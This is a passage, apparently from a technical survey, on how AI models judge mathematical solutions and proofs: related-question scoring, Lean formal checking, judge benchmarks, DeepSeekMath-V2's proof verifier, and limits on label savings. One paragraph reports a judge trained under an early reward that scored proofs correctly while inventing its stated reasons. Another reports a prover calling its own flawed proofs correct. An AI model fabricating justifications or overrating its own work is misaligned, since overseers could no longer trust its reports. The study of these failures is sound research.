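Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, use a solution as a worked example instead of inspecting it. A model reads the solution and then tries a related question whose answer is known. If the method is sound, it should help the model more often than a faulty one does. The score of a solution C is the model's average success on such questions:

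U(C) = average over related questions Q* of P(model solves Q* after reading C)

For the counting problem, the related question might be how many integers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 4 or 6. A model that copies the method that produced 53 will add 15 and 10 to get 25. The correct method also subtracts the five multiples of 12, which gives 20.

Son and colleagues tested this on research-level mathematics. Each problem came with one solution by an expert and nine by models, four of which were correct. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the AUC was 0.714 for ordinary judging and 0.796 for the new method. Both methods used 64 runs per solution.

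The results are also relevant to the hidden-solver model. As problems became harder for gpt-oss-120b, the gap between its average scores for right and wrong solutions shrank sharply. A small gap remained even on problems it almost never solved in 64 attempts, so it could still detect some errors by inspecting solutions. Scores based on related questions stayed much more reliable on hard problems.

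On easier problems, the new method has no advantage, because a model can solve the related question whatever example it reads. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, ordinary judging was better on contest problems, with an AUC of 0.691 compared with 0.640. On two sets of graduate-level problems taken from papers, ordinary judging was close to chance (0.513 and 0.488), while the new method reached 0.620 and 0.698. The labels for these problems came from models, not experts. The method's main drawback is that someone has to find related questions of suitable difficulty with reliable answers.

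### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to judge whether a proof is valid. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model that could never have found the proof can run the checker and rely on the result.

The checker can't verify that the formal theorem matches the original question. If a formal version of the counting problem starts at 0 instead of 1, the provable answer is 48, because 0 is divisible by 3. Lean would accept a proof of 48, and a person or a model would have to notice the mismatch. The same problem arises when *LeanPRM* (2026) labels training data for a judge of ordinary written proofs. It counts a proof as correct only if the Lean version passes and a second model confirms that the written steps match the Lean version.

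Translation can also make a system too strict. *LeanSide* (2026) uses Lean to check proofs that people write in ordinary language. Experts reviewed 137 of these proofs and found 56 fully correct. The system marked 11 of the 56 as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

Lean also gives a proof that fails at the last step the same result as nonsense, so a policy in training learns nothing from coming close. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models can judge formal proofs themselves. It contains 250 pairs, each with a correct Lean proof and an incorrect one. The incorrect proofs range from ones with a single altered detail to long, impressive arguments that don't work. A judge must pick the correct proof whichever one is shown first, so random guessing scores 25%.

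| Judge | Right when the correct proof comes first | Right when it comes second | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Selene-1-70B (trained to judge) | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 37.2% | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |

The last two models specialise in writing Lean proofs, and Gödel-Prover-V2-32B was the best judge among the specialists. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that skill at proving doesn't carry over to judging, perhaps because these models train on correct proofs and rarely have to find errors.

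The specialists may also have lost the ability to follow judging instructions. DeepSeek-Prover almost always chose the first proof. Gödel-Prover was right in only about 36% of showings, below the 50% expected from random choices, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no usable verdict. It was right only 46% of the time even when the wrong "proof" was Python code, which some judges without Lean training spotted nearly every time. These results show that the models are poor judges as they stand, but are weaker evidence of whether they could recognise a bad proof after some training in judging.

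Claude Opus 4.5's lead also warrants some caution, because the same model wrote or altered the incorrect proofs. Even so, it chose correctly in only 46% of the pairs where the error was a single small change, which Lean always detects.

### Judges of written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and no program can settle whether such proofs are valid. A judge that could find errors in proofs it could not write itself would be the strongest counterexample to the hidden-solver model.

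Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of this type. It lists the problems in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first the reward depended on the format and on how close the score s′ was to an expert's score s:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Under this reward, the judge could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported problems were real, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The second judge's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate.

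Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, so repeated judging becomes more useful. A majority vote fails if most attempts miss the flaw. Shao and colleagues instead take the lowest score among many attempts and keep it if the second judge confirms enough of the objections behind it. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of finding a flaw, eight attempts have an 83% chance of finding it at least once. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way replaced human labels entirely.

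The final model both wrote and judged proofs. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. On problems that it did not fully solve, it typically found the real flaws in its own proofs. This is direct evidence that a model can check proofs of problems it cannot solve, though Shao and colleagues do not report how many such flaws it found. Before they trained the model to assess itself, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found errors.

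*AdvancedMathBench* tested eleven models on proving 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and on judging 91 proofs of the same problems. Better provers were better at rejecting invalid proofs for a sound reason (rank correlation 0.78). But they also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, so proving ability correlated only weakly with overall judging performance (0.21). On the full set of 888 proofs, when GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a proof, it was nearly always because of a harmless omission or choice of notation.

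The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, proved only about 6% of the 31 problems, yet it accepted 96% of the valid proofs and rejected 32% of the invalid ones for sound reasons. Those rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.64, whereas the hidden-solver formula would allow about 0.53 for that solving rate. Chen and colleagues don't apply the formula to proofs, and these figures mix easy and hard problems. The result still suggests that reading a proof helps a judge in a way that its own attempts do not, although this judge missed most of the errors.

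Training can help a weak prover judge proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a fairly weak prover, on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. The resulting judge checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5, the best prover. However, the test had only 94 proofs, and the judge may have trained on other proofs of the same problems and learned some of the solutions from the experts' notes.

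Better prompts also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones at judging competition proofs, but up to 25% less consistent. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Judges can still fail badly when the problem is wrong. In one case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), the task was to prove a false statement in algebra. Some models invented a proof, in part by claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which a standard textbook example refutes. Human graders gave these proofs 0, while nearly every leading judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. One faulty step was enough to reject the argument, but the judges seem to have assumed that the statement was true.

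### How many labels can a weak judge save?

If a judge is too unreliable to trust on single answers, it might still help estimate how often a policy is right. A researcher can collect the judge's verdicts on many answers, obtain true labels for a few, and use the labelled answers to correct the judge's bias:

estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (true label − verdict) on the labelled answers

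Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. However many verdicts the researcher collects, they can increase the effective number of true labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the policy it evaluates is right, then ρ² is at most ½, and the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. This limit applies to any correction method that is right on average and treats each verdict as a plain yes or no.

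The saving in labels is often much smaller. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 80% of the time, but their squared correlation with the truth, ρ², is only 0.18, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 820. A judge that accepts every answer is also correct 80% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

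In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities helped somewhat, but the factor remained below 2 when the policy was stronger than the judge.

The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, because the judge can then be more accurate than the policy. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the maximum factor for probability scores corrected by the method above rises from 2 to 4.
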